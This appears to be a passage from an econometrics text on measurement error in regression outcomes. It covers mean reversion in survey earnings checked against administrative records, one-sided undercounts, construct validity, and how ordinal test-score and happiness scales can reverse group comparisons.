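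Measurement error in the outcome can make quantile regression understate how much a coefficient differs across quantiles, which Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019) call compression bias in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models*. They simulated 500 data sets of 100,000 observations in which one coefficient rises from 1.105 at the 10th percentile to 2.460 at the 90th. With the noisier of two classical errors, quantile regression estimated these coefficients as 1.367 and 2.107 on average, so the difference between them was 45% too small. Sampling error is negligible in data sets of this size, so more observations would not have removed the bias.

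Their solution is to estimate the distribution of the error and the quantile coefficients together, by maximum likelihood. They applied it to census data on white American men in their forties. For 2000, the corrected return to education at the top of the wage distribution was more than three times the return anywhere else, while ordinary quantile regression showed only a twofold difference. The method treats any additive part of wages that is independent of education and experience as error. Some of that part may be luck, which affects what people are actually paid. To the extent that it is luck, the ordinary estimates describe the distribution of wages better.

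### Errors related to the truth or to the regressors

The rest of this section returns to least squares and drops the assumption that the error is classical. A simple alternative is

w = δY* + γX + ν,

where ν is noise unrelated to everything else. If δ is negative, people with high true values understate them relative to people with low ones, and economists call the error *mean-reverting*. If γ is positive, people with a high X overstate the outcome relative to others with the same true value. Substituting for w and then for Y* gives

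Y = (1 + δ)Y* + γX + ν = (1 + δ)α + [β(1 + δ) + γ]X + (1 + δ)ε + ν.

The last two terms are unrelated to X, so least squares converges to the term in square brackets, β(1 + δ) + γ.

If the true return to schooling is 10% a year, δ is −0.15 and γ is zero, the estimate converges to 10% × 0.85 = 8.5%. In the illness questionnaire, the slope fell by a fifth because δ was −0.2.

On its own, δ multiplies every slope in the equation by the same factor. A variable with no effect still appears to have none, the ratio of two effects is correct, and signs change only if δ is below −1. But γ can make a variable with no effect appear to have one, because the slope converges to γ when β is zero. It can also hide the bias from δ. With δ at −0.15, a γ of 0.015 would bring the estimated return to schooling back to exactly 10%, and a γ of 0.03 would push it up to 11.5%.

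The total bias, δβ + γ, is the slope from a regression of w on X. A researcher who has both the true and the recorded outcome can therefore estimate the bias without separating δ from γ. *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) derives a general version of this result that also allows for errors in the regressors.

### Respondents who report a best guess

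Mean reversion can occur even when nobody is embarrassed about a high or low income. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, consider people who know their memory is unreliable and report their best prediction. Suppose average earnings are £30,000 and someone vaguely remembers earning £50,000. Very high remembered figures are more often too high than too low, so the person's best prediction is lower, perhaps £45,000.

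A respondent's best guess is uncorrelated with its own error, because otherwise the respondent could use the correlation to improve the guess. The error must therefore be correlated with the true value. In this example, everyone moves their report a quarter of the way from what they remember to the average, so δ, the slope from regressing the error on the true value, is −0.25, and the estimated slopes in a regression with the reported outcome shrink by a quarter.

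If the best guess is a regressor instead, the true regressor Z equals the guess X plus an error unrelated to X. Substituting this into Y = βZ + ε gives Y = βX + (β × error + ε). The term in brackets is unrelated to X, so the slope is unbiased. For these respondents, error in the outcome biases the slope and error in a regressor does not, which is the opposite of the usual advice.

The standard remedy for a mismeasured regressor, instrumental variables, can then make the estimate worse. An *instrumental variable* is related to the true regressor but not to the errors. The method divides the instrument's covariance with Y by its covariance with X. If respondents did not use the instrument when guessing, their guesses vary too little with it, which makes the denominator too small and the estimate too large.

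An earlier version of the paper stresses that the bias depends on the information respondents use, and that coefficients can come out too large as well as too small. For example, if people take their own schooling into account when guessing their earnings, graduates adjust their memories towards the average for graduates. This adds a positive γ that exactly offsets the negative δ, so the estimated return to schooling is correct. It is doubtful that survey respondents reason like this, but someone who has forgotten their earnings may well think of what people in similar jobs earn.

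### One-sided errors

Some outcomes are nearly always undercounted. In December 2017 the official death toll from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64, while a later study estimated 4,645. Millimet and Parmeter (2019) use this example in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, along with others such as deaths in civil wars, where reporters may never reach remote areas, and corruption, where the data contain only officials convicted in court. Bound and colleagues found the same kind of error in a survey of factory workers, who reported barely a third of the unemployment spells in their employer's records.

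An undercounted outcome can be written as Y = Y* − u, where Y* is the true value and u is never negative. If u is unrelated to X, it lowers the intercept and leaves the slopes unchanged. An error that is symmetric around zero can vary more at some values of X than at others without biasing the slopes. An undercount that does so usually biases them, because a change in the spread of a one-sided error usually changes its mean too.

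For example, suppose that researchers measure deaths in logarithms and that the undercount, u, is the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average undercount is then about 0.8s. If s is 0.5 in villages with telephones and 1 in villages without, the average undercounts are 0.4 and 0.8. Villages without telephones will appear to have a third fewer deaths, even if the true numbers are the same.

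Millimet and Parmeter simulated errors like these in an equation with two regressors, each with a true slope of 1. In the mildest case, the error had only about a tenth of the variance of the equation's own disturbance. Their design implies that least squares then converges to slopes of about 0.92 and 1.06. These biases would go unnoticed in a sample of 100, because they are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.10. With 10,000 observations, the standard errors fall to about 0.01, so the estimates are several standard errors from the true slopes, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slopes less than 10% of the time.

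One possible correction for the undercount is a *stochastic frontier* model, which comes from research on the efficiency of firms. It assumes that the disturbance is symmetric and that the undercount has a particular one-sided distribution, whose spread may depend on X. It then uses the skewness of the residuals to separate the two. In Millimet and Parmeter's simulations, the method worked well in large samples when its assumptions were correct, but less well otherwise.

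They also applied the stochastic frontier model to an earlier study of killings by Maoist rebels in 3,857 Nepalese villages. With least squares, the coefficient on the poverty rate was −0.006, with a standard error of 0.105. With the stochastic frontier model, it was 0.26 or 0.36, depending on how the spread of the undercount varied, and both estimates were statistically significant. An undercount is plausible, since the government later raised its official death toll above the total in the database. But the true number of deaths might also be skewed, with a few villages suffering far more or far fewer deaths than their characteristics would suggest. The residuals alone cannot show how much of the skewness comes from undercounting.

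### Checking answers against payroll and Social Security records

To estimate δ and γ, researchers need a second, better measure of the same outcome. Most of the evidence concerns earnings.

Bound and colleagues used the Validation Study of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), a long-running American household survey. In 1983 interviewers questioned 418 workers at one large manufacturing company, which also gave the researchers access to its payroll records. Four years later they interviewed 341 of the same workers again, along with 151 more who were paid by the hour. The researchers treated the payroll figure as correct and the difference between a worker's answer and that figure as the error.

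Among men, the error in log annual earnings fell as true earnings rose, with δ between about −0.10 and −0.17 depending on the year. Bound and colleagues concluded that survey data could understate the effects of other variables on earnings by 10 to 17%. For hourly pay, which they calculated by dividing reported earnings by reported hours, the corresponding bias was close to zero in one year and 30% in the other.

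The range of 10 to 17% assumes that γ is zero, so that the error is related to schooling or experience only through earnings. The same study shows that this assumption can fail badly. Bound and colleagues regressed log earnings on education, years with the company and earlier work experience, once with the workers' answers and once with the payroll records. For 1986, the estimated return to a year of education was 2.5% with the answers and 1.8% with the records. Both are low because everyone worked for the same firm. Mean reversion alone would have lowered the estimate from 1.8% to about 1.5 or 1.6%, so more educated workers must have overstated their pay relative to equally paid colleagues, by roughly 1% for each year of education.

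The 1982 errors distorted a different coefficient, the return to a year with the company, which was 1.1% in the answers and 1.4% in the records. Bound and colleagues traced this to layoffs. Workers who had been unemployed for part of 1982 tended to overstate their earnings, perhaps because they reported what they made in a typical year. Unemployment was also more common among workers with fewer years at the company. The pattern disappeared in 1986, when there were no layoffs, so a correction based on one year's errors would have been wrong for the other.

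Earnings differ less among workers at a single unionised firm than among workers in general, which makes errors of a given size more serious. Bound and Krueger (1989) studied a broader group in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*. They started with 27,485 heads of household in the Current Population Survey, the main American survey of employment, and linked their answers for 1976 and 1977 to the earnings that employers had reported to the Social Security Administration. After they excluded people whom they could not link or whose jobs were not suitable, 2,924 men and 465 women remained. The records capped earnings at $16,500 in 1977, and nearly half of the men earned more than that. Bound and Krueger filled in the earnings above the cap by assuming that the logarithms of reported and true earnings follow a joint normal distribution.

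About 12% of the men and 14% of the women below the ceiling reported earnings that matched the record to the dollar, and more than 40% came within 2.5% of it. For women, the errors were almost unrelated to recorded earnings, as the classical assumptions require. The variance of their errors in 1977 was 0.051, compared with 0.625 for true log earnings. If the regressors explained 30% of the variance in true log earnings, a researcher would need about 12% more data for the same precision as with error-free earnings.

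For men, the correlation between the error and recorded earnings was more negative than −0.4 in both years. Dividing their covariance by the variance of recorded earnings gives a δ of about −0.2. That alone would make a 10% return to schooling appear to be 8%.

Yet when Bound and Krueger regressed the errors on schooling, age, race and other characteristics, they found little bias. The coefficients on men's schooling were 0.000 in 1976 and −0.002 in 1977, with standard errors of 0.002 and 0.003. If a year of schooling raised men's earnings by 7%, a δ of −0.2 and a γ of zero would have produced a coefficient of −0.014, so either something offset the mean reversion or it was not real.

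Men reporting their best guesses could explain the result, provided that they took their schooling into account. If they did report best guesses, true earnings should also rise one for one with reported earnings, and in Bound and Krueger's estimates the slopes for men were 1.02 and 0.97. But slopes this close to one could also arise if the men reported their earnings correctly and the errors were in the records.

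### Errors in the records

Let the record be R = Y* + r, where r is noise. A researcher who trusts the record calculates the error in the answer as Y − R, which is really w − r. Even if w is classical, the covariance between w − r and R is −var(r), so the researcher finds mean reversion with a δ of

−var(r) / (var(Y*) + var(r)).

Noise in the record with a quarter of the variance of true earnings is enough to produce a δ of −0.2, because a record that is too high by chance makes an accurate answer look like an understatement. This noise is also unrelated to schooling, which would explain why the men's errors were unrelated to schooling.

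Bound and Krueger gave several reasons to doubt that this problem mattered much. The most persuasive is that women's errors showed almost no mean reversion, and there is no obvious reason for Social Security records to be more accurate for women. The results also changed little when they kept only men with a single employer, whose records should be the most reliable. Finally, noise in the records could account for all the mean reversion in the men's 1977 data only if it made up about nine tenths of the variance of the apparent errors, and it is hard to believe that the men's answers were so nearly perfect.

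*Measurement Error and Misclassification* (Kapteyn and Ypma, 2007) raised the more damaging possibility that some records belonged to the wrong people. Suppose a woman earns £40,000 and says so, but the researcher has linked her to the record of a part-time worker who earned £5,000. She will look like a low earner who exaggerated her earnings eightfold. Kapteyn and Ypma used linked survey and register data on Swedes aged 50 and over to fit a model in which both the survey answers and the links to records could be wrong. Once they allowed for mismatches, most of the mean reversion disappeared.

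The model needs a way to identify true earnings, since neither source is automatically correct. Kapteyn and Ypma treated an answer and a record as correct if they agreed to within 1,000 kronor a year, as did 14.8% of their sample. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, varied this share using British data and found that some results depended on it. Their later paper, *Reconciling Reports* (2023), extended the model so that a record could be wrong even when it belonged to the right person, and again found no mean reversion in the survey answers. Bingley and Martinello (2014), in *Measurement error in income and schooling, and the bias of linear estimators*, reached a similar conclusion with Danish data.

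The most careful comparison so far, *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings* (Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues, 2025), fits the extended model to Austrian and British data with the same definitions of earnings. Reliability in the table is a measure's squared correlation with true log earnings.

| | Austria | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 5,662 | 5,971 |
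| Records belonging to someone else | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Correctly linked records containing an error | 43% | 32% |
| Mean reversion in survey answers (δ) | −0.012 | 0.007 |
| Reliability of survey answers | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Reliability of linked records | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Neither estimate of mean reversion is statistically distinguishable from zero. By this measure, the survey answers are better than the records earlier researchers used to check them.

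Mismatches affecting 3 or 4% of people could matter so much because the mismatched records were extreme. In Austria, typical true earnings were about €23,000 a year, but a typical mismatched record showed about €1,900. The estimates of Bollinger and colleagues imply that if every survey answer had been perfect and these mismatches had been the only errors in the records, a researcher who trusted the records would have found a δ of about −0.29 in Austria and −0.20 in Britain. Both values are as large in magnitude as any in the early American studies.

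The German results are less clear-cut. Martin (2025), in *We Might Both Be Wrong*, linked survey answers to pension records, which gave 33,690 observations, and fitted Kapteyn and Ypma's original model. Martin counted an answer and a record as equal if they differed by no more than a set limit. The estimated δ was between −0.07 and −0.08 with limits of €5 to €75 a month, but only −0.006 with a limit of €100. The original model may exaggerate mean reversion because it does not allow for errors in correctly linked records. In the Austrian and British data it gave −0.055 and −0.019, both larger in magnitude than the extended model's estimates.

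Instead of assuming that the records are true, these models assume that errors are normally distributed, that errors in the two sources are independent, and that both sources are right when they agree. A worker who receives some pay in cash and reports it to neither the tax authority nor the interviewer would violate the last two assumptions. Mismatches are also a less likely explanation for the results of the PSID Validation Study, in which researchers worked directly with one company's payroll. Strong mean reversion no longer looks like a general feature of survey earnings, but a δ of −0.1 in a particular survey would not be surprising.

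This dispute is mainly about δ, and a researcher who wants to know the bias in a particular slope can partly avoid it. That bias is the slope from regressing the error on X. Noise in the records that is unrelated to X makes this regression less precise but does not bias it. Mismatched records do bias it, but only by about 3% of β if 3% of the records belong to other people chosen at random. Bad records are therefore a less plausible explanation for the overstated return to education in the PSID study than for the mean reversion, although the overstatement appeared in only one of the two years.

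## Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

The researchers who compared survey answers with payroll and Social Security records agreed on what earnings are, even though they disagreed about which source to trust. Many other outcomes have no agreed definition, so data on them can be free of mistakes and still measure the wrong thing.

Suppose the researcher in the illness example replaces the questionnaire with employers' registers of sick leave. The true averages were 0, 1 and 4 weeks of illness for people with no, one and two chronic conditions. Average sick leave might be 0, 0.9 and 0.6 weeks, because many people with two conditions have stopped working. People with two conditions would then appear healthier than people with one, even though the registers are accurate to the day.

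Researchers can detect noise by repeating a measurement, because two noisy readings of the same person usually differ, and they can remove most of it by averaging. Neither method works on the error in the sick-leave register, which gives the same figure every time. For people with two conditions, the systematic outcome error m − m* is −3.4 weeks, and more careful bookkeeping would not reduce it.

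### Validating a concept that nobody can observe

A doctor could check whether someone is ill, but psychologists often study attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, which they call *constructs*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to tell whether a test measures a construct.

Their main example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A person who only wants to predict sweating needs to know nothing else. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations. For example, it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

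Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further evidence. The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly students think while receiving electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Methodologists now call a measure's relationship to the things it should be related to *convergent validity*, and its distinctness from the things it should be distinct from *discriminant validity*.

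That "should" depends on a theory, which Cronbach and Meehl call a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observable things. If the predictions hold, the psychologist can keep believing that the test measures anxiety, but the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, in the measure used for comparison, or in the theory.

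The network can also lead researchers to replace the standard they started from. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. But thermometers gave more regular results than touch, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why. People now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

A recorded outcome can correlate highly with the construct it measures and still give a biased regression slope. Let Y* and X be unrelated, each with mean zero and variance one, and let the recorded outcome be Y = 0.9Y* + 0.44X. The correlation between Y and Y* is 0.9, but a regression of Y on X has a slope of 0.44, when the true slope is zero. An analyst therefore needs discriminant evidence about the particular regressors in the equation. In a study of anxiety and social class, the test's negligible correlation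 with class would matter more than its correlation of 0.68 with another anxiety scale, which might share its faults. But the negligible correlation supports the test only if there is reason to think that anxiety itself is unrelated to class.

Psychologists cite this account more often than they apply it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have used such networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

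### The definition and its implementation

Economists have traditionally worked with prices, schooling and employment, whose definitions are fairly settled. Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *The Measurement Revolution?* that construct validity now matters more to economists because they increasingly study things like trust and the quality of institutions. Dell and Rambachan distinguish construct validity from *observational validity*, the degree to which a procedure carries out a stated definition, whether or not the definition is good.

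Dell and Rambachan give the example of economic policy uncertainty, which economists measure from newspapers. One researcher counts articles that contain words for the economy, policy and uncertainty. Another uses a language model to judge whether each article conveys uncertainty about economic policy. A third considers only federal policy. All three methods are defensible, and each may produce a different series. Dell and Rambachan recommend that researchers first write a rubric that defines what counts and how to treat borderline cases, and then score each method against it.

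Suppose an article reports that a new budget has ended the uncertainty over economic policy. A keyword count would include the article because it contains all the right words, but a sensible rubric would exclude it, so the count fails on observational validity. Now suppose trained readers perfectly apply a rubric that covers only federal policy. If the question is why firms are postponing investment, and many of them are worried about state taxes, the definition is at fault because it leaves those taxes out.

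The distinction divides the systematic outcome error in two. Write d(x) for the average outcome among units with X = x if someone applied the stated definition perfectly. Then

m(x) − m*(x) = [m(x) − d(x)] + [d(x) − m*(x)].

The first bracket is the error in applying the definition, and the second is the error in the definition. All of the error from forgetful respondents to the illness questionnaire was in the first bracket, while all of the error in the sick-leave register is in the second. The two errors can offset each other, so applying a bad definition more accurately may move the estimates further from the target.

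A researcher can estimate the first bracket, but not the second, by having experts apply the definition to a random sample. Economists use this method to correct AI-generated labels. Dell and Rambachan call the experts' labels "ground truth", as is customary, but stress that the term means only that the experts carefully applied a stated definition.

For the second bracket they return to Cronbach and Meehl, whose method they compare with *partial identification*, an econometric approach that accepts a range of possible values when the data and credible assumptions do not determine a single one. Each prediction in the network rules out some candidate measures, so together the predictions narrow the choice of measure, though none settles it alone.

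Cronbach and Meehl give a numerical example. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures share, so at least 16% of the variance in the test scores does not reflect creativity. If the scores also correlate 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then perhaps at least 36% of the variance does reflect it. The share due to creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity.

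The comparison has a weakness because econometric bounds are only as good as their assumptions, and here the assumptions come from a theory of the construct that is in doubt. Dell and Rambachan acknowledge that when the theory is weak, a failed prediction may be evidence against the theory rather than the measure.

### Test scores

Even a test that measures the right skill may not measure it in meaningful units. A scale is *ordinal* if only the order of its values means anything, like finishing positions in a race. It is *interval* if equal differences represent equal amounts, like temperature in degrees. Economists routinely average test scores, but averages require an interval scale.

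Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, show why this matters with a hypothetical perfect test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. A child scores a, b, c or d for mastering none, one, two or all three. Two Black children score a and c, and two white children score b and c. A year later every child has learned one more skill, so the Black children score b and d and the white children score c and d.

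If the scores count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average gap is half a skill in both years, or about 0.6 standard deviations. But if the second skill is trivial, so that b and c are almost equal, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero between the two years. If instead the first and third skills are trivial, it rises from zero to 1.15. The test contains no information about which skills matter most.

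Modern tests rely on *item response theory*, which estimates a pupil's ability θ from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones. This looks like an interval scale. But define φ = e^θ and B = e^b, and the same formula becomes φ^a / (φ^a + B^a), which fits every answer equally well. Pupils with θ of 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, while their values of φ are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Bond and Lang report that most specialists accept this argument, although a minority believe that certain scales of this type have equal intervals.

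Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that the reading gap between Black and white American children was modest when they entered kindergarten and grew quickly afterwards. Bond and Lang took scores for 11,414 children from the survey Fryer and Levitt had used and searched for order-preserving changes of scale that made the gap's growth as small or as large as possible. They also looked for the scale on which kindergarten scores best predicted third-grade scores. The gaps are in standard deviations.

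| Scale | Start of kindergarten | End of first grade | End of third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Smallest growth | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Largest growth | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Best prediction | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The scale on which the gap grows most gives little weight to most differences among low scores, which would make sense if nearly all children start school knowing very little of what the test covers. The scale on which it grows least compresses the middle of the range and stretches the ends. On the scale that predicts best, all the growth comes after first grade. In a second survey with a different reading test, the gap rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on the original scale but fell from 0.24 to 0.19 on the scale that best linked the kindergarten scores to an earlier vocabulary test.

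One solution is to convert test scores, which have no natural unit, into a measure that has one. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) replaced each score with the average years of education that children with that score eventually completed. If kindergartners who scored 11 later completed 10.6 years on average, a score of 11 became 10.6.

Noise in the test scores also makes the measured gap too small. A child with a very high score has usually been lucky, so the average education of high scorers understates what a child of truly high ability would achieve. If ability and noise are both normally distributed, noise shrinks differences between groups in the same proportion as it shrinks a regression slope when the regressor is noisy. Suppose the true gap is 0.9 years in every grade, but only 50% of it remains in kindergarten and 80% in seventh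 grade, because young children's scores are noisier. The measured gap would grow from 0.45 to 0.72 years even though the true gap had not changed. Bond and Lang estimated the shrinkage using scores from earlier tests. After correction, the gap was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of education in reading and almost a full year in mathematics. In the version published in 2018, they concluded that race played no part in how the gap developed over those years, and that socioeconomic differences explained most or all of the gap.

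This result answers a different question from the one Fryer and Levitt asked. The new scale measures the education that a child's score predicts. If children with low kindergarten scores tend to later attend worse schools, the kindergarten gap on this scale includes the effect of those schools. Bond and Lang warn against concluding that nothing after kindergarten matters. Researchers still have no unit for measuring how far apart two groups are in what they can read today.

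### Average happiness

Surveys often ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers compare the averages of different groups. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that these comparisons are almost never justified without further assumptions.

1. Happiness varies continuously, and each answer covers a range of it. Everyone places the boundaries between answers at the same levels. (Bond and Lang doubt this but grant it for the sake of argument.)
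2. Happiness has an order but no known unit, so any set of numbers that preserves the order describes it equally well.
3. One group is therefore happier on average only if its average is higher for every such set of numbers. This requires *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that at every level of happiness, the happier group has at least as large a share of its members above that level.
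4. The answers alone almost never establish dominance, because they do not show where people are within each range.
5. Researchers fill in the missing information by assuming a distribution, usually the normal. But one normal distribution dominates another only if their standard deviations are exactly equal, and in large samples the estimates almost never are.

Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* traces the second premise to economists such as Lionel Robbins, who persuaded their colleagues in the early to mid twentieth century that measuring the strength of people's feelings was impossible and unnecessary.

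For the fourth premise, Bond and Lang (2018) give, in an empirical appendix, the exact condition for ranking group A above group B without any assumption about the distribution. Nobody in A can give the lowest answer, nobody in B can give the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer must be at least the share of B giving the middle one. None of the data they examined came close to meeting this condition, because every group had people who gave each answer.

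The fifth premise follows from a line of algebra. If the groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the shares of each group below a level u are equal when (u − μ₁)/s₁ = (u − μ₂)/s₂, or

u = (μ₂s₁ − μ₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂).

Such a point always exists unless s₁ equals s₂. The group with the larger standard deviation has more people below any level lower than that point and more people above any level higher than it, so neither group dominates the other. Bond and Lang give an example with the boundaries between the three answers set at 0 and 1.

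| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |
| Average happiness, if normal | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation, if normal | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Group B looks happier. But the distributions cross at the 13th percentile, and below that point group B has more people. Now replace every level of happiness H with −e^(−cH), where c is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but enlarges the differences among unhappy people, so the distribution has a long tail on the left. The new average is −exp(−cμ + c²s²/2), which a large standard deviation reduces. The groups draw level at

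c = 2(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.68² − 0.59²) ≈ 1.75,

using unrounded figures. At c = 2 the averages are −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so group A is now happier. The required transformation isn't extreme. At c = 1.75, happiness would be less skewed than American incomes are, though in the opposite direction.

Bond and Lang's appendix applies the method to nine well-known findings. One is the Easterlin paradox, the observation that a country's average happiness often doesn't rise as the country gets richer. If happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, its average fell slightly in American data for 1973 to 2006 as income per person rose, and its spread also fell. The negative relation disappears at a c of about 0.68, and the relation is positive and statistically significant at c = 2.25. Comparisons between countries can change even more. In the 2016 draft, Ghana is among the five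 happiest of 57 countries under the normal distribution but ranks 55th under a left-skewed distribution with c = 2. The finding that married people are happier than those who have never married survived by that draft's standards, because reversing it would take an implausible amount of skewness.

Bond and Lang also rejected the first premise, that everyone uses the answers in the same way. They could test it where a survey offered more than three answers, provided they assumed that happiness was normally distributed on some scale, and they rejected it every time. In British data, disabled people appeared to choose one of the top answers at much lower levels of life satisfaction than other people did. This more familiar kind of error corresponds to a positive γ in the previous section, where people with a high X overstated the outcome relative to others with the same true value. It would bias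 a comparison even if happiness had a good unit.

### Replies to Bond and Lang

Some of the replies concern the numbers that researchers attach to the answers. Suppose the three answers count as k₀, k₁ and k₂, in increasing order. A group's average is then

k₀ + (k₁ − k₀) × (share above the lowest answer) + (k₂ − k₁) × (share giving the highest answer).

In the example, both shares are larger in group B, at 81% against 80% and 28% against 20%. Group B therefore has the higher average whatever numbers are assigned to the answers. Relabelling the answers can reverse a comparison only if the difference between the groups changes direction somewhere along the scale. Kaiser and Vendrik make the general point that reversals are possible only when a variable has different effects at different levels of happiness, and they derive a simple test for whether relabelling could produce one.

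Bond and Lang's own reversal instead changes the scale within the answer categories, and it depends on group B having more people in deep misery. The survey contains no direct evidence of such people. Their existence follows from the assumption that happiness is normally distributed and from the wider spread of group B's answers. A critic who rejected the reversal for that reason would also have to give up the normal distribution, on which the usual statistical models of happiness depend. Bond and Lang argue that either the results can be reversed or the model is invalid.

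Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that only some scales are believable. They cite evidence from economics and psychology that people use response scales roughly linearly, so each step up represents about the same increase in happiness. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the standard demographic variables, whether they used relabelling or Bond and Lang's method.

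This contradicts the second premise, since "the same increase" has a meaning only if happiness has a unit. Bond and Lang say that their argument works whether happiness has no unit or has a true scale that nobody knows. The disagreement is therefore about how much the evidence on response scales shows. That evidence seems strong enough to rule out extreme transformations for comparisons within one country. It is weaker support for a ranking of 57 countries, whose people may use the words differently.

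Another reply is to compare medians, as Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. The person in the middle of a group stays in the middle under any transformation that preserves order, so if group B has the higher median on one scale, it has the higher median on every scale that preserves that order. This solves the problem with the second premise but not the problem with the fourth. In the example, the median person in both groups is "pretty happy", and only the assumed distribution places one above the other. Comparing medians also ignores how miserable the most miserable people are, which may be what a government cares about most.

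Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, look for the missing information in how long people take to answer. People tend to answer more slowly when their happiness is close to the boundary between two answers, so among those who say they are very happy, the quickest to answer are probably the happiest. Liu and Netzer confirmed this pattern in an online survey and used it to test the usual assumptions about the distribution of happiness. The assumptions failed in some cases, but the evidence was broadly consistent with the qualitative conclusions of conventional models.

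Response times can show whether one distribution dominates another without assuming normality, so they are the most direct answer to the fourth premise. The method requires that equally happy people in different groups take the same time to answer, after any adjustment for their general speed. If the distributions cross, response times will only confirm it, and the ranking of averages will still depend on the scale.

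### Logs and other transformations

Economists often transform outcomes, most commonly by taking logarithms. This can change the quantity they are estimating, although they usually describe it as a choice of functional form.

This is easy to see with incomes because they have a unit. Suppose one occupation pays everybody £30,000, while another pays half its members £10,000 and half £60,000. The second has the higher average income, £35,000, but the lower average log income, 10.11 compared with 10.31. A log income of 10.11 corresponds to about £24,500. A regression on an indicator for occupation fits the two averages exactly whether the outcome is income or log income, so neither regression has the wrong functional form. They rank the occupations differently because one estimates the difference in average income and the other estimates the difference in average log income.

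In general, an analyst who replaces Y* with h(Y*) replaces the target E[Y* | X] with E[h(Y*) | X]. If h is a straight line, as in a change from pounds to dollars, only the units change. If h is curved, the new target also depends on how the outcome is spread out at each value of X. Let

log Y* = a + bX + ε,

where ε is normal with mean zero and variance s²(x). The average logarithm is a + bx, while the average of Y* itself is exp(a + bx + s²(x)/2). If the variance is the same at every x, then b describes the proportional change in average income as well as the change in average log income, and the analyst loses nothing by taking logs. If the variance depends on x, the two can move in opposite directions. This is the same calculation that reversed the ranking of happiness.

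An analyst who wants average income in pounds but expects it to grow exponentially with X can keep income as the outcome and fit the curve exp(a + bX). This changes the functional form but not the quantity being estimated. Transforming a regressor also changes only the form. So does taking logs of the outcome when the target is a median, because the median of the logs is the log of the median (at least with an odd number of people).

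The borderline case is easier to classify if the analyst has said which average they want. Many analysts take logs because the residuals look better, a reason to do with functional form, and then interpret the result as if it described average income. In the identity, the difference between average income and the average implied by the log equation belongs to m − m*. No amount of flexibility in an equation for log income will remove this difference, but an analyst who also models the spread of log income can convert the result back to average income.

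Test scores and happiness have no natural unit, so transforming them does not move the analysis away from an original target. Choosing the scale is part of defining the construct. Bond and Lang note that even tying test scores to adult earnings leaves a choice between wages and log wages, which they consider essentially a judgement about welfare. A wage scale gives an extra £1,000 the same weight for everyone, while a log-wage scale gives an extra 1% the same weight, so a given sum counts for more among the poor.

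### If there is no true value

This raises an objection to the concept of systematic outcome error, m − m*. If there is no fact about how much happier one person is than another, then m* does not exist and a survey cannot mismeasure it.

A strict version of this view defines the construct as whatever the procedure produces, so policy uncertainty is the number of articles containing certain words. Dell and Rambachan call the equivalent position for AI-produced measures internally consistent. But researchers with different word lists would then be studying different things, and none of their results would be informative about the others. They also could not claim to have found anything about uncertainty in the ordinary sense, which was the reason for counting the articles.

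People can also disagree about a construct without making error meaningless. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second psychologist that a test is valid and the first that it is not. The test has a definite error for each of their targets, m₁* and m₂*. The psychologists have to say which target they mean, but once they do, the first bracket of the divided error, m − d, is an ordinary empirical matter, even if they never agree on the second bracket.

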